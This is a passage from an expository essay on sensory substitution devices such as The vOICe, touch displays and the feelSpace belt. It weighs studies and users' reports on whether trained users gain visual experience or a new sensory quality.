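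The seven had lost their sight at ages 1, 3, 4, 4, 9, 12 and 35. The four who lost it earliest could still perceive a little light, while the other three had no vision.

Ortiz and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and estimated where in the brain it came from. Before training, these seven people's strongest response to the lines was in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, and after training it was in the visual cortex. The eleven who saw nothing showed no such shift. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the seven had in effect learned a form of synaesthesia, and *Seeing sounds and tingling tongues* raises the same possibility for sensory substitution in general.

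The participants' reports of seeing lights are more convincing than the brain recordings. The descriptions are specific, and the published procedure doesn't mention telling anyone to expect lights. But Ortiz and colleagues divided the blind participants into groups only after hearing what they had experienced, and they recorded from just 32 scalp channels, which locate brain activity only roughly. After training, the difference in visual cortex activity between the seven who reported lights and the eleven who didn't was barely statistically significant. The brain's early response to touch became faster only in the seven, from about 120 to 92 milliseconds, but they had started slower, and the difference between the two groups' changes did not reach significance.

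### Visual cortex at work without seeing

After training, the sighted participants' strongest responses to the lines were also in visual areas, but they felt only touch. Activity in those areas was not enough to make them see anything, which makes it hard to infer visual experience from the recordings.

One reason may be that much of the "visual" cortex processes shape or movement whichever sense the information comes from. When blindfolded sighted people identify bottles and shoes by hand, parts of their visual cortex show patterns of activity similar to those produced when they look at the same kinds of object. The 2011 review by Kupers and colleagues also describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of a region that responds to movement made blindfolded sighted people worse at detecting changes in the speed of a pattern rotating under their fingers. The region was helping them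 judge movement, but nobody takes this to mean that they saw it.

Visual areas can also respond to light without the person's awareness. The same review describes patients who had lost an entire hemisphere of the visual cortex to surgery. Light in the blind half of their visual field activated visual areas in the remaining hemisphere, although they did not know anything had appeared.

In other cases, the activity may contribute nothing to the task. The conference abstract *In a Case of Longstanding Low Vision* (Silson, Gouws and colleagues, 2022) describes a person known as S, who reads highly magnified print by eye and Braille by touch. Brain scans showed that the part of S's visual cortex that normally serves the centre of gaze responds to Braille, but magnetic stimulation indicated that S did not need it to tell the characters apart.

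### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A pulse to the visual cortex felt like touch in the tongue study, whereas a touch to the skin looked like light in the palm study. Both studies involved blind people and touch training, so something else must account for the difference.

Age at onset of blindness explains part of the difference. In the palm study, six of the seven people who went blind between the ages of one and twelve saw lights, compared with one of the seven who went blind at sixteen or later and none of the four blind from birth. Ortiz and colleagues suspect that touch training can recruit the visual cortex only if it has had some visual input, but not too much. With so few people, the pattern could be due to chance. It also doesn't reconcile the palm and tongue studies, because four of those who saw lights had lost their sight by the age of four, while the early-blind people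 in the tongue study saw none. The late-blind person who felt touches on the tongue is a counterexample to the rule that late rerouting produces dominance, but only a single case.

Those four early-blind people still had some light perception, so their visual cortex had never entirely stopped receiving signals from the eyes. That may be why activity there still produced visual sensations. But three people with no remaining vision also saw lights, and four others who could perceive light felt only touch. All seven who saw lights could perceive light or had been able to for at least nine years. This agrees with the tongue study, where everyone who saw phosphenes had been able to see before.

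The seven may have been imagining the lines. After more than 200,000 of them, a person might picture each one automatically, and one man did speak of "seeing in my mind". The close match with the lines on the palm doesn't count against this, because participants who could feel a line's direction could also have imagined it correctly. But visual memory can't be the whole explanation, since the sighted participants and most of those who lost their sight as adults had plenty of it and saw nothing. Hurley and Noë describe a test that would help. People who see numerals in colour can immediately pick out a shape made of 5s among mirror-image 2s, which other people struggle to find. If the seven could use their lights to find a pattern that they could not find by touch alone, that would be good evidence that they were seeing something. Imagery explains the tongue sensations even less well, because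 it would have to be imagery of touch, produced by a pulse to the visual cortex and only after training.

The remaining difference is how the experimenters activated the brain. A line on the palm sends a signal through the skin to the touch cortex, and in the seven it seems to have reached the visual cortex too. A magnetic pulse starts in the visual cortex and may spread to the touch cortex. If each area keeps producing its own kind of sensation, the palm signal would produce light and the pulse would produce touch. The tongue study would then be a case of dominance after all, but neither study showed that the signals travelled this way.

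Hurley and Noë could explain the lights differently. Their theory predicts dominance in passive people, and the participants kept their hands still and had no control over the lines. One could test this by training two groups of blind people on the same tongue display, letting only one group control the camera, and then stimulating the visual cortex in both. The area should defer only in the group that controlled the camera. *Sensitive and critical periods* mentions a blind man who had trouble reading Braille while he was having visual hallucinations and recovered when they stopped. If the same part of his visual cortex was involved in both, it could switch between touch and vision without new training, which would be hard to fit with the theory even if the experiment gave the predicted result.

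Seeing light would be a new basic quality for a person who had never seen it. Ortiz and colleagues classify four of their participants as completely blind from birth, but their table lists faint light perception for two of these. The other two might never have seen anything, and both felt only touch. Two people are too few to rule out a new quality. The remaining participants can't provide evidence of one, because the seven who saw lights saw a kind they already knew.

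## Camera images heard as sound

Some people who lost their sight as adults say they can see rooms and furniture when they use The vOICe, a computer program that turns camera images into sound played through headphones. Experienced users describe whole scenes with depth, whereas the participants in the palm study who saw anything saw flashes and lines. Because these users remember sight, they can also compare the experience with it, which Guarniero, blind from birth, could not do.

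### How a picture becomes a sound

The engineer Peter Meijer published The vOICe in 1992. According to its *Introduction and Overview*, the computer first reduces the camera image to 64 by 64 pixels, about ten times as many points as Bach-y-Rita's chair had vibrators. It then plays the image one column at a time, from left to right. Each pixel in a column has its own tone, and pixels higher in the image have a higher pitch. Brighter pixels are louder, and black areas are silent. By default, a new image follows about once a second. According to The vOICe's *Image to Sound Mapping [Part 2]*, the program marks the start of each sweep by adding a click or by moving the sound from the left ear to the right.

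Suppose the camera points at a bright line on a black background, running from the bottom left corner to the top right. If the sweep takes one second, each column lasts about 16 milliseconds. The first column has a single bright pixel at the bottom, which makes the lowest tone. The bright pixel rises steadily to the top by the last column, so the user hears one tone slide upwards for a second. If the line slopes the other way, the tone slides down. A horizontal line makes a steady tone, and a vertical one makes a very short burst of all the tones at once.

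Suppose a picture has two bright dots, a low one a quarter of the way across and a high one three quarters of the way across. The user hears a low beep and then, half a second later, a high beep. The delay gives the horizontal distance between the dots, and the difference in pitch gives the vertical distance. If the high dot is directly above the low one, both tones sound during the same 16 milliseconds, and the user has to tell them apart. A sighted person would find both arrangements equally easy. Hamilton-Fletcher and Chan (2021) point out in *Auditory Scene Analysis Principles Improve Image Reconstruction Abilities* that users of The vOICe have trouble identifying or following several things that sound at the same time. A camera view of an ordinary kitchen produces dozens of tones at once.

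In *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations*, Meijer (1992) converted the sounds back into images to check how much of the picture they preserved. The images were good enough for him to conclude that the sounds represent the scene usefully. This test showed what a computer could recover from the sounds, which might be much more than a listener could. Meijer acknowledged that he had shown only technical feasibility, and he called for tests with blind people that treated those blind from birth and those who had once seen as separate groups.

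### What two experienced users described

*Visual experiences in the blind induced by an auditory sensory substitution device* (Ward and Meijer, 2010) describes two long-term users of The vOICe, PF and CC. PF lost her sight later in life, and many of her messages to Meijer, dated between 2000 and 2005, are on the device's website. The website labels CC "early blind", but Ward and Wright (2014) say that she lost her sight gradually and was registered blind at 33. CC herself mentions a time when her sight was better.

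PF started with still images from a scanner and found them hard to interpret. She made faster progress once she could walk around her house with a camera and a laptop. At first, she noticed only sounds, and learned what a doorway sounded like as she approached and passed it. After a few months, she no longer had to concentrate on the sounds, and the shapes began to seem like solid objects. She noticed depth later, in November 2000, when she turned back to the kitchen sink after drying her hands and was startled to see that the bowl was deep, like a well she had looked into as a child. She stepped away and came back to check, and the impression was still there.

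In July 2000, PF compared the view to looking through dirty glasses. Her later descriptions were more specific. In 2002, she compared it to black-and-white television. In 2003, she pointed the camera at a box and made out a picture with four lines of print underneath. As late as February 2005, she was shocked to see the gap between a bookcase and a filing cabinet, and said that such experiences of depth came "randomly and unexpectedly".

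After a few months with the device, CC began to see cars driving up the side of a building. She didn't understand this, but someone at work thought she was describing perspective. This makes sense, because a road that runs away from the camera rises towards the horizon in the image, so a car driving off moves up the image and its sound rises in pitch. By 2010, she was choosing rugs and clothes by their patterns.

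Several features of these experiences have no counterpart in the signal:

- The sound delivers a picture in slices, but PF experienced whole views. When Meijer asked her about the delay between images, she turned her head slowly back and forth and could barely detect it. She compared the effect to a flip book.
- The code has no tone for distance. A user has to get depth from the layout of the picture, such as one object overlapping another.
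- Loudness stands for brightness, but a loud sound isn't bright in the way that a lamp is. PF nevertheless described very white light fading through greys to black.
- The basic code leaves out colour. PF's early messages say that she saw none, but she told Ward and Meijer that her memory had since begun to colour in familiar things, such as grass and leaves.

This evidence warrants caution. Meijer invented the device, chose the messages for the website and co-wrote the study. According to the website, the selection isn't representative, and other users may have disliked the device and given it up. PF also had a little sight left, a "grey fog" through a slit in her left eye, although she said the light she got from The vOICe was different.

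Some of her anecdotes are also weaker evidence than they first appear. She once listened to a CD on headphones while doing housework and immediately began walking into walls and tables. She concluded that she was missing the information from The vOICe, and compared it to going blind again. But the music would also have masked the echoes and footsteps that blind people normally use to get around.

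### Disrupting the visual cortex of one user

In *Functional Recruitment of Visual Cortex for Sound Encoded Object Identification*, Merabet and colleagues (2009) tested one of the two women. They used a brain scan to find a part of her visual cortex that was active when she identified objects with The vOICe, and then disrupted that area with repeated magnetic pulses. She became much worse at identifying objects through the device. The same pulses did not affect her performance on a visual imagery task.

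So her recognition depended on her visual cortex, but as with touch, that cortex might have been working out shapes without producing any visual experience. Amedi and colleagues (2007) had already studied an area called LOtv, which responds to the shapes of objects that people see or touch. They scanned seven expert users of The vOICe, five sighted and two blind, one of them from birth. They also scanned five sighted people who had only memorised which soundscape went with which object. The area responded in the experts, who could extract shapes from the sounds, but not in the people who had memorised the pairings.

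An experimenter could test whether the visual cortex also produced a picture by asking the user, during the pulses, whether the picture had faded and whether she still heard the sound normally. If only the picture faded, it would be hard to maintain that she had just been hearing tones and drawing conclusions from them.

### A learned form of synaesthesia

Ward and Meijer proposed that these users have acquired (learned) synaesthesia, which Ortiz and colleagues also suspected in their palm study. On this account, users still hear the soundscape, but it also causes a visual experience. If hearing turned into vision instead, the sound should lose its auditory quality.

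The users' descriptions fit the synaesthesia account better. PF said she usually didn't notice the soundscapes but could hear them if she listened, like a television in the background. Music seemed to her to be between her ears, while the images from the soundscapes stretched across the front of her head from temple to temple. CC liked the patterns of Moroccan tiles because their sound repeated like the chorus of a song, so she was evidently still hearing the sound.

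In ordinary synaesthesia, a person for whom Monday is red will usually say so again years later, though another synaesthete may give it a different colour. Users of The vOICe should be consistent too, but only because the program always turns height into pitch. Maimon, Yizhar and colleagues (2022) observe in *A case study in phenomenology of visual experience with retinal prosthesis* that the code should leave little room for users to differ from one another. Consistency is therefore poor evidence of visual experience, since somebody who had learned the code perfectly and saw nothing would also give the same answer every time.

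Involuntariness is a more useful test. A synaesthete doesn't decide to see red when she hears "Monday". PF was sewing with the television on when she glanced over her shoulder and saw the rectangle of a picture she had forgotten was on the wall. Ward and Meijer's users also saw images when the device was off. Everyday noises set these off, particularly noises in the program's frequency range. Such images give the user no information about the room, so she has no reason to work them out, and they are much easier to understand as involuntary experiences.

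Some laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion, though it comes from much briefer training. In *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device*, Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray used a version of the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Their participants had to identify sounds while irrelevant images appeared. After the participants had trained with a conversion device, the images affected how well they did this. They had apparently begun to process the sounds partly as they process pictures, and couldn't keep the two separate. This is evidence of automaticity, meaning processing that is fast, needs little attention and can't be switched off at will. But automatic processing doesn't have to involve visual experience, since reading is also automatic and people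 can read the word "dog" without picturing one.

PF and CC differ most from ordinary synaesthetes in how they acquired the condition. Ordinary synaesthesia arises without a device or training programme, and The vOICe's *Artificial Synesthesia for Synthetic Vision* uses this difference to define the artificial kind. PF needed months of daily practice. Her images also help her locate objects such as the filing cabinet, whereas experiencing Monday as red has no such use. One could reasonably argue that the two conditions should not share a name.

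Calling the experience synaesthesia leaves open whether it has a new quality. A synaesthete who sees Monday as red already knows red from looking at things, so an extra experience need not have a new quality. Farina, in *Neither Touch nor Vision*, uses the synaesthesia account as part of an argument that a new modality emerges, but Ward and Meijer's own explanation depends partly on their users' memories of sight.

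### Are the users picturing things from memory?

PF already knew her house well before she heard it through the program. She wrote in her first message that she could picture what her hallway would look like if her eyes worked, and that her mind filled in whatever the program left out. A critic can say that she recognised a sound, knew which object made it, and then imagined that object.

Another user's first day fits that description closely. RS, who had been totally blind for four and a half years, pointed the camera at a painting of the Last Supper that had been in his family for nearly a century, and it reappeared very clearly in his mind's eye. He had no training yet, so he probably wasn't seeing the painting through the sound. He had studied its brush strokes as a child and knew where it hung. When he turned the camera on his wife, whom he had also seen many times, he heard only a "squishy"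 sound that he couldn't interpret.

The case described by Maimon and colleagues makes the role of memory clearer. Their participant, GB, had low vision from birth and became totally blind at 44. He had a retinal implant that produced flashes of light by stimulating the eye electrically. He also trained for about nine months with the EyeMusic, a device similar to The vOICe that reduces the image to 50 by 30 pixels and adds a code for colour. He came to see yellow as soon as someone mentioned it. He could also imagine purple, which the EyeMusic doesn't represent, but more slowly. GB said that he already had this ability and that the training had strengthened it, and he described the change as one in "the recall of visual memories".

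GB also pictured colours that no device had given him. His daughter had told him his front door was brown, so he saw it as brown when somebody knocked, though he knew he was imagining the colour. His implant couldn't detect colour either, but he quickly came to see a dark shape beside the pavement as a green hedge. If the brown came from memory, the yellow may have too, and the EyeMusic may only have made it come faster.

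GB's use of "see" should also make us careful about PF's famous remark that soundscapes are not just sound but sight. GB said he saw with the EyeMusic but refused to say he saw with the implant, although its flashes are plainly visual. The implant gave him edges that disappeared when he stopped moving his head, while the EyeMusic let him identify a banana (in one filmed session, after 43 seconds). He seems to have used "see" to mean getting a recognisable picture of something, and a user can sincerely mean that without telling us much about the quality of the experience.

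Defenders of the visual account can reply that memory doesn't explain *what* the users see. PF might have remembered the picture on her bedroom wall, but she said she was stunned to find four lines of print on the box. CC's climbing cars are better evidence, because someone who was only remembering what streets look like would have imagined the cars on the road. Her mistake came from the signal. She took height in the image for height in the world, and the result puzzled her.

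The magnetic stimulation experiment gives this reply some support, because the pulses impaired recognition through The vOICe without affecting the imagery task. So the user wasn't relying only on the processes she used for ordinary imagery when she identified an object. But recognition might take two steps, first working out the shape from the sound and then picturing it. If the pulses disrupted the first step, the result would have been the same.

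The objection and the reply are compatible. The sound can indicate that there is a rectangle on the left, while memory supplies what a white rectangle looks like. This is close to Ward and Meijer's own view that the experience depends both on visualising the sound as it arrives and on earlier sight. Critics and defenders may still disagree about whether to call this perception or very well-informed imagery, but either way the whites, greys and edges are of a kind that PF already knew from her years of sight.

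### Users who have never seen

People blind from birth have no visual memories to draw on, so a visual experience would be much more surprising in them, and it would be a new basic quality. *Designing sensory-substitution devices*, a review of the field, cautions that PF's remark about sight may not apply to them, because she had been able to see for years and was probably using brain areas that had once processed sight.

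Messages from such users on The vOICe's website are enthusiastic, but they describe something different. MT, who has been blind since birth, could tell a CD from a floppy disk on her desk soon after she started. She wrote that she had heard the thing and thought it was a circle. On her first walk outdoors, she learned that trees made a rough, broken sound and began to anticipate them. She constantly writes that she "saw" or "looked at" things, but when she says what they were like, she describes sounds. In 2007, she wrote that she had become more aware of things such as whether a candle was lit, without knowing how she knew, but that she wasn't sure she would "go so far as to call it seeing".

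Lack of practice might explain the difference, since MT said she didn't use the device every day. That explanation works less well for AS, who was also blind from birth and had been wearing The vOICe for about a year and a half when he wrote in 2004. He said that he could now see the sunrise and that the device had given him a new birth, but also that it was not the same as seeing the way others do. He didn't describe any quality besides sound. PL, a third user blind from birth, checks screen designs at work by listening for how many "blurbs of sound" come in quick succession.

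These people may have had experiences that they couldn't put into words. Someone who had never seen light would have no reason to call a new quality "light". Nobody seems to have asked MT or AS whether the soundscapes had come to involve anything other than hearing. Still, their descriptions contain no sign of a new quality, only new knowledge and skill and, in MT's case, awareness of objects she could otherwise have detected only by touch.

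The most likely explanation of the reports from GB, PF and CC is that training gave them a new way to bring back visual qualities they already knew. PF said that the depth she experienced was vision as she remembered it. GB compared his experience with the EyeMusic to activating a part of the brain that had been asleep for years, although he had first called it "a whole new space", which sounds like a report of a new quality.

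## Four accounts of sensory substitution: reading, spatial awareness, tool use and a new sense

Philosophers have mostly asked whether people like GB, PF and CC see or only hear, and whether users of the touch devices see or feel. Several authors think both answers are wrong. They compare a trained user to a reader, to someone who perceives only space, to a person with a new tool, or to someone with a new sense. Having a new sense sounds most like experiencing a new sensory quality, but perceiving only space would be at least as strange.

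### A second route, like reading

Some people say that the user of a sensory substitution device sees, and others say that she hears. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, object to an assumption both sides share, that using the device is a sense, a single channel running from a receptor to an experience. They compare it to reading, which isn't a channel of that kind. A child who is learning to read already understands speech. Her teacher gives her a code that connects letters with the sounds of words she knows. This gives her a second route to those words, through her eyes, which builds on the route through her ears. Learning the code doesn't let her see any new colours or shapes on the page.

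Deroy and Auvray think that learning to use The vOICe is like learning to read. A new user already knows what a right angle is, from sight or touch, and has to learn what one sounds like in the program's code. At first she works out the shape from the sound, and later she recognises it at once. With practice, the new route through sound becomes quicker and less dependent on the old one through sight or touch, but never fully independent of it.

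Reading works on three levels that affect one another: letters, whole words and meaning. A reader can identify a word letter by letter or as a whole, and its meaning helps either way. For a user of The vOICe, a rising tone is like a letter, because it stands for one sloping line. The whole sound of a bottle is like a word, and what she knows about bottles is like its meaning. Familiar words can hide mistakes in their letters, so most people read "jugde" as "judge" without noticing. Deroy and Auvray predict the same kind of error with sound. If a user knows the sound the device makes for her kettle well, an experimenter should be able to reverse one small feature of it without her noticing. With an unfamiliar object, she should have to pick out one line at a time, as people do with the letters of a long, unfamiliar word.

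A person can also memorise whole items without learning the code. Some children recognise the word "car" as if it were a picture, which doesn't help them read "cat". A beginner with The vOICe can likewise memorise the sound of a cup, but if the analogy holds, each further object will take her just as long to learn. The brain scans by Amedi and colleagues fit this distinction, since the results differed between people who could extract shapes and people who had only memorised pairings.

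Other training results are harder to interpret. Users identify a new object faster if it belongs to a category they trained on, which Deroy and Auvray take as a sign that knowledge about objects guides recognition. But two chairs also look alike, so they produce similar sounds, and that similarity alone might explain the faster identification. Deroy and Auvray knew of no experiment with impossible figures or other shapes that users could know nothing about. Such an experiment would help show how much of the skill depends on prior knowledge.

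The analogy with reading suits The vOICe better than Bach-y-Rita's chair, as Deroy and Auvray acknowledge. The chair presents a square as a square pattern on the back, so users have much less code to learn, and people who have seen squares should need less teaching.

The reading account also predicts what a user will notice. Fluent readers barely notice the shapes of letters, though they can if they want to. An experienced user should likewise stop noticing the soundscape but be able to hear it on demand, and PF described exactly that. Deroy and Auvray go further in *Beyond vision*. They think the sounds disappear unless the user makes a special effort to listen. On their view, perceiving a shape through the device is unlike seeing a stove's heat in its red glow, where a cook still sees the red. CC, with her Moroccan tiles, doesn't quite fit this view, since she was at least sometimes aware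 of the pattern and the sound together.

Reading can bring back a familiar quality without adding a new one. Many people hear a friend's voice in their heads when they read a letter from that friend, but the ink looks the same as it always did. Soundscapes may have given PF her pictures in much the same way. The analogy would also explain why MT and AS, who were blind from birth, described sounds and knowledge but no pictures. They had first perceived objects through touch and hearing.

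Deroy and Auvray's main argument against counting device use as a sense is that users are slower and less accurate than people using sight, and also than people using touch or hearing in the ordinary way. If the trouble lies in learning a code, better cameras won't remove it. But much of the trouble may come from the skin, which loses part of the picture before any decoding can begin. Loomis, Klatzky and Giudice, in *Sensory substitution of vision*, describe experiments that added a matching array of lamps to an early version of Bach-y-Rita's system. People were as bad at recognising letters on the lamps as on the back only when the experimenters blurred the lamps so heavily that each one spread wider than the whole display.

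Touch is limited by more than blur. In another experiment, people identified raised pictures with one finger, or looked at the same pictures through an equally small and blurry window. They got about 47 per cent right either way. Doubling the size of the window raised the score for sight to 80 per cent, but adding a second finger hardly helped touch. Touch is evidently also worse than sight at putting the pieces together, even when people have no new code to learn. Poor performance with the touch devices is therefore weak evidence that users are reading.

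The analogy is hardest to apply to users who perceive something they had no earlier way of knowing about. The psychologist who had his "aha" experience in Bach-y-Rita's chair had at least read about the effect he felt, so Deroy and Auvray can say that he recognised a pattern he already understood. They would find this harder to say of Guarniero, unless touch had already acquainted him with something like the two-dimensional space he described.

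### Experience of space and nothing else

Martin and Le Corre, in *Sensory Substitution is Substitution*, also reject both usual answers, but they still think users perceive. In their view, the skin or the ear only delivers the signal, and a trained user experiences space.

In neuroscience, Pascual-Leone and Hamilton (2001) proposed that some brain areas are "metamodal", meaning that they perform one kind of computation whichever sense provides the input. Such an area might look purely visual only because sight usually provides the best input. Martin and Le Corre borrow the term for their argument and also call information metamodal if any sense could potentially provide it.

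This resembles Aristotle's idea of properties that several senses share, but it covers more. Sight is ordinarily the only human sense that gives both the shape of an object and its distance, so a user who perceives both may seem to be seeing. Martin and Le Corre point out that some fish perceive both through electricity, and that bats get size and distance from echoes. A person could also perceive that one object is hiding another without seeing it. In Martin and Le Corre's thought experiment, a user sweeps her camera along a stick that passes behind a glass. She feels the pattern for the stick, then something different, then the stick's pattern again, and they believe she would feel a single stick continuing behind the glass. White and colleagues found that actual users could describe partly hidden objects.

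Martin and Le Corre make their most detailed case with the Ponzo illusion, which uses converging lines. Renier and colleagues (2005) presented the illusion to blindfolded sighted people through a device that turns images into tones. The participants were susceptible to it, though less so than people who looked at the figure, and Renier and colleagues concluded that perception through the device is visual. Martin and Le Corre reply that people can get the same illusion by feeling the figure with their hands, including people who went blind early, so susceptibility to it doesn't show that someone is seeing.

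The early-blind people in Renier's own experiment did not experience the illusion, which is a problem if the illusion doesn't depend on sight. Martin and Le Corre suggest that these participants didn't know how flat pictures represent depth, and some of them did say that the figure reminded them of a trestle holding up a table. But if the early-blind people who felt the illusion in the touch experiments did so from raised drawings, which are also flat, inexperience with pictures can't be the whole explanation.

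Loomis and colleagues give independent support to the idea that the senses share spatial information, and they distinguish more carefully between three ways this might work. The brain might convert everything into the format of one preferred sense, as when a sighted person pictures what her hand is feeling. It might instead label each piece of information with the sense it came from but use it all in the same way. They prefer a third possibility, an "amodal" representation that doesn't record which sense the information came from. They reserve the term "metamodal" for the shared computation.

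In one experiment, people learned some locations by touch and others by sight, and then judged the direction from one to another. Judgements between a touched location and a seen one were not significantly slower or less accurate, as they should have been if the brain stored the two kinds of location in different formats. Wolbers and colleagues scanned blind and sighted people while they explored Lego models of rooms by hand. A brain area that responds to scenes was active in both groups. In sighted people, activity in this area rose and fell with activity in the visual cortex when they looked at scenes, but not when they used their hands, so they were probably not just picturing the rooms.

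But the sharing isn't automatic. Within two days of surgery that gave them sight, three people could match shapes by sight alone or by touch alone, but they could not match a felt shape to a seen one. Five days later, without further training, they had improved significantly.

None of these experiments shows what it is like to perceive through an amodal representation, because a person can judge a direction accurately without having a purely spatial experience of it. Martin and Le Corre rely mostly on what users say to support the claim that the experience is purely spatial. They compare seeing a phone across the room with hearing it ring there. The look and the ring are different, but they think the experience of distance is the same and usually escapes notice because colour or sound accompanies it. A trained user who no longer felt any buzzing would experience distance on its own. Distance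 would not be a new basic quality for her, since she has experienced it all her life, but experiencing it alone would be new. It is also very hard to imagine such an experience, for example of a square across the room that has no colour, makes no sound and presses on nothing.

The proposal depends on the sensations going away, but they may only go unnoticed. Farina quotes a report by Bach-y-Rita and Kercel (2003) about a user of the tongue display who could still perceive "purely tactile sensations" during a task when asked to concentrate on them. If the tingling is there whenever she checks, it may have been there all along. Martin and Le Corre also argue that her sensations can't have moved to a distant door the way a cane user's seem to move to the tip of the cane, because the door isn't connected to her body. At most, this shows that she doesn't feel the tingling at the door, and she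 may still feel it on her tongue.

Light and colour are the hardest cases for this account. Seven people in the palm study saw lights, and PF saw whites, greys and some colours. Martin and Le Corre treat the lights as illusory by-products. They suggest that in people who once saw, the brain had so often processed position together with brightness that a touch signal about position also set off some brightness. They suspect that PF's colours came from memory or imagination. They may well be right, although they admit they can't explain why other people in the palm study who had once seen reported no lights. But even on this explanation, some users' experience isn't purely spatial. The signal isn't purely spatial either, because the device in Renier's experiment, like The vOICe, makes brighter points louder. It therefore transmits brightness even if no listener ever experiences it as light.

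### Tools that change what a person can do

Farina credits Auvray and Myin (2009) with the view that users gain a new kind of perception. They compare the devices to pen and paper, sketchpads and calculators. Few people can multiply 347 by 68 in their heads, but most can do it on paper, because they can write down the intermediate results instead of remembering them. Auvray and Myin argue that a device similarly extends and transforms what its user can perceive, and that the result is not equivalent to any sense the user had before.

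The best evidence comes from very simple devices. Loomis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a light sensor on the finger activated a single vibrator and let people steer towards a point of light. They also cite work by Siegle and Warren (2010) in which one vibrator was enough for distal attribution. A single vibrator can't draw a shape on the skin, so the user learns nearly everything from how the vibration changes as she moves.

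This new form of perceptual interaction entails a new sensory quality only on a theory that identifies the two, such as O'Regan and Noë's. On other theories, the finger sensor looks like a counterexample, because a woman sweeping her finger about can find a lamp by a method she never had before and still feel an ordinary buzz. Auvray and Myin claim that the user's experience changes, and it surely does in some respects, but such a change need not involve a new sensory quality. A chess player experiences a board differently after ten years of practice, though the pieces still look the same black and white.

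The tool account doesn't easily explain why everyday noises still gave PF and CC images after they took the device off, since a tool such as a calculator does nothing when it isn't being used. Defenders could reply that using a tool can leave a habit behind, as people who train on an abacus sometimes go on to calculate with an imaginary one. But they do this to get an answer, whereas PF and CC's images came without their trying.

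### A sense made from two old ones

Farina accepts that users don't have ordinary vision, but he thinks Block and Prinz conclude too quickly that users must therefore be feeling or hearing. He proposes instead that practised users have a new sensory modality, produced by a learned form of synaesthesia in which vision blends with touch or hearing.

For laboratory evidence, he relies on an experiment by Auvray, Hanneton and O'Regan (2007). They trained six blindfolded sighted people on The vOICe for about fifteen hours and asked which sense they would compare the experience to. By Farina's count, five of the six gave answers that were neither simply visual nor simply auditory. Participants were more likely to compare the experience to vision or a new sense when locating an object than when recognising one. One participant said it was visual when finding an object and auditory when identifying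 its shape. Deroy and Auvray add that some participants compared it to an unusual sense, such as sonar.

The participants might have had one experience that mixed sight and sound, or they might have switched between the two. Farina recognises both possibilities, but argues that even frequent switching would eventually produce a blend. It need not, just as somebody who speaks French at home and English at work isn't speaking a third language. If a participant's experience was visual while he found the object and auditory while he identified it, he was having a familiar kind of experience at each moment.

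The sonar answers are also inconclusive. None of the participants knew what sonar feels like to a bat, so they may have meant only that they could find things by listening, which they could. Deroy and Auvray also warn that the question, which invited participants to choose a sense, may have led them to guess what the experimenters expected.

Farina also argues that experience with the devices shares several features that Cytowic and Eagleman (2009) attribute to synaesthesia. He says it is involuntary, consistent, memorable and extended in space, although it doesn't usually carry emotion, which is also on their list. Some of these features are too common to support the comparison. Ordinary sounds also seem to come from somewhere, and by "memorable" he mainly means that users learn the code thoroughly, as typists learn a keyboard. Farina adds that some neuroscientists explain both synaesthesia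 and device use by the activation of existing brain connections that are normally suppressed, but he admits that he has no evidence that the same process occurs in both.

The images that PF and CC had without the device are better evidence, because they suggest that training had changed how these women responded to sound in general. Even so, they are evidence of a new mixture, not a new basic quality. Farina describes the new perception as having both visual components and auditory or tactile ones, and PF already knew what it was like to see white and to hear a tone. The combination may have been new to her, like the pianist's unfamiliar chord, but sight or hearing had already supplied everything he describes in the experience. He calls the perception "partially new" and concedes that the case for synaesthesia rests on two people's reports.

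A mixture might still deserve to be called a sense. Farina counts Deroy and Auvray as supporters of this view, and in *Beyond vision* they say that something new emerges from the existing senses. But in the same chapter they distinguish their view from the idea of a sixth sense, and in their 2012 paper they call the relation "not of emergence". The two statements about emergence conflict less than they seem to, because in 2012 they were denying that a user gains a skill or sense that retains nothing of the old ones, and in both works the new skill develops from senses the user already has.

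People blind from birth are the hardest case for Farina, because they have no visual quality to blend with sound or touch. Either training would have to create one, which would be a new basic quality, or they would experience only sound or touch. The two people whose reports Farina mainly relies on can't settle the question, because both had once been able to see.

### What each account predicts

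All four accounts predict that experts will attend more to objects and less to the signal, so reports of this shift can't decide between them. Their predictions differ more for people who have never seen and for experts who have taken the device off. In the last column, only Farina discusses actual reports, and the other three entries are inferred from what the accounts say about trained use. "Inferred" marks these and the other entries that go beyond what the accounts state.

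| Account | Beginner | Expert | Person blind from birth | Expert who removes the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Hears noises or feels vibration, and works out one feature at a time or memorises whole patterns | Recognises familiar objects at once, misses small errors in them, and returns to single features for unfamiliar ones | Can learn the code by linking it to what touch and hearing have taught her, but sees no pictures (inferred) | Has nothing to read, though a sound that resembles the code might call an object to mind (inferred) |
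| Spatial awareness | Feels or hears the signal itself | Experiences objects in space, with no tactile or auditory quality; people who have seen may also get illusory lights | Has the spatial experience without lights or colours | Loses the spatial experience that the device provided; any remaining images come from memory or old associations (inferred) |
| Tool use | Has to attend to the device and how it responds (inferred) | Perceives through the device in a way that matches no existing sense | Gains new abilities, with or without a new quality (inferred) | Loses the new abilities and has no images (inferred) |
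| New sense | Hears or feels the signal in the ordinary way (inferred) | Has an experience that blends vision with hearing or touch | Either gains a visual quality for the first time or has no blend at all (inferred) | May still see images when she hears ordinary sounds, as PF and CC reported |

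## The vibrating compass belt

PF and CC had both been able to see, so the whites, greys and depth they described could have come from memory. However, nobody is known to have a conscious feeling of north that they could remember. Many animals sense the earth's magnetic field, but researchers haven't reliably observed this in humans, as König and colleagues note. So if someone wearing the feelSpace belt described a quality unlike vibration or anything else she knew, memory of a lost sense would not explain it.

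Memory can still contribute in other ways. Wearers already know what it is like to face in a direction, to picture a map, and to sense that home is behind them. Someone who starts picturing the railway station beyond the houses is using ordinary visual imagery, even if the belt prompted it.

The belt is useful because people lose track of their turns. Suppose a walker misjudges each turn by about five degrees, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. The errors partly cancel, but after sixteen turns she will typically be off by about twenty degrees. A belt with thirty motors has one every twelve degrees, so the active motor should never be more than about six degrees from north, however many turns she makes. Her direction errors no longer accumulate, though she still has to keep track of how far she has walked.

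### The first wearers

The first belt, which Nagel and colleagues tested in 2005, had thirteen motors. Only one ran at a time, because wearers found it irritating when several did. Kärcher, Fenzlaff and colleagues (2012), in *Sensory augmentation for the blind*, describe four hypotheses that Nagel's team proposed about how far a wearer might absorb the signal:
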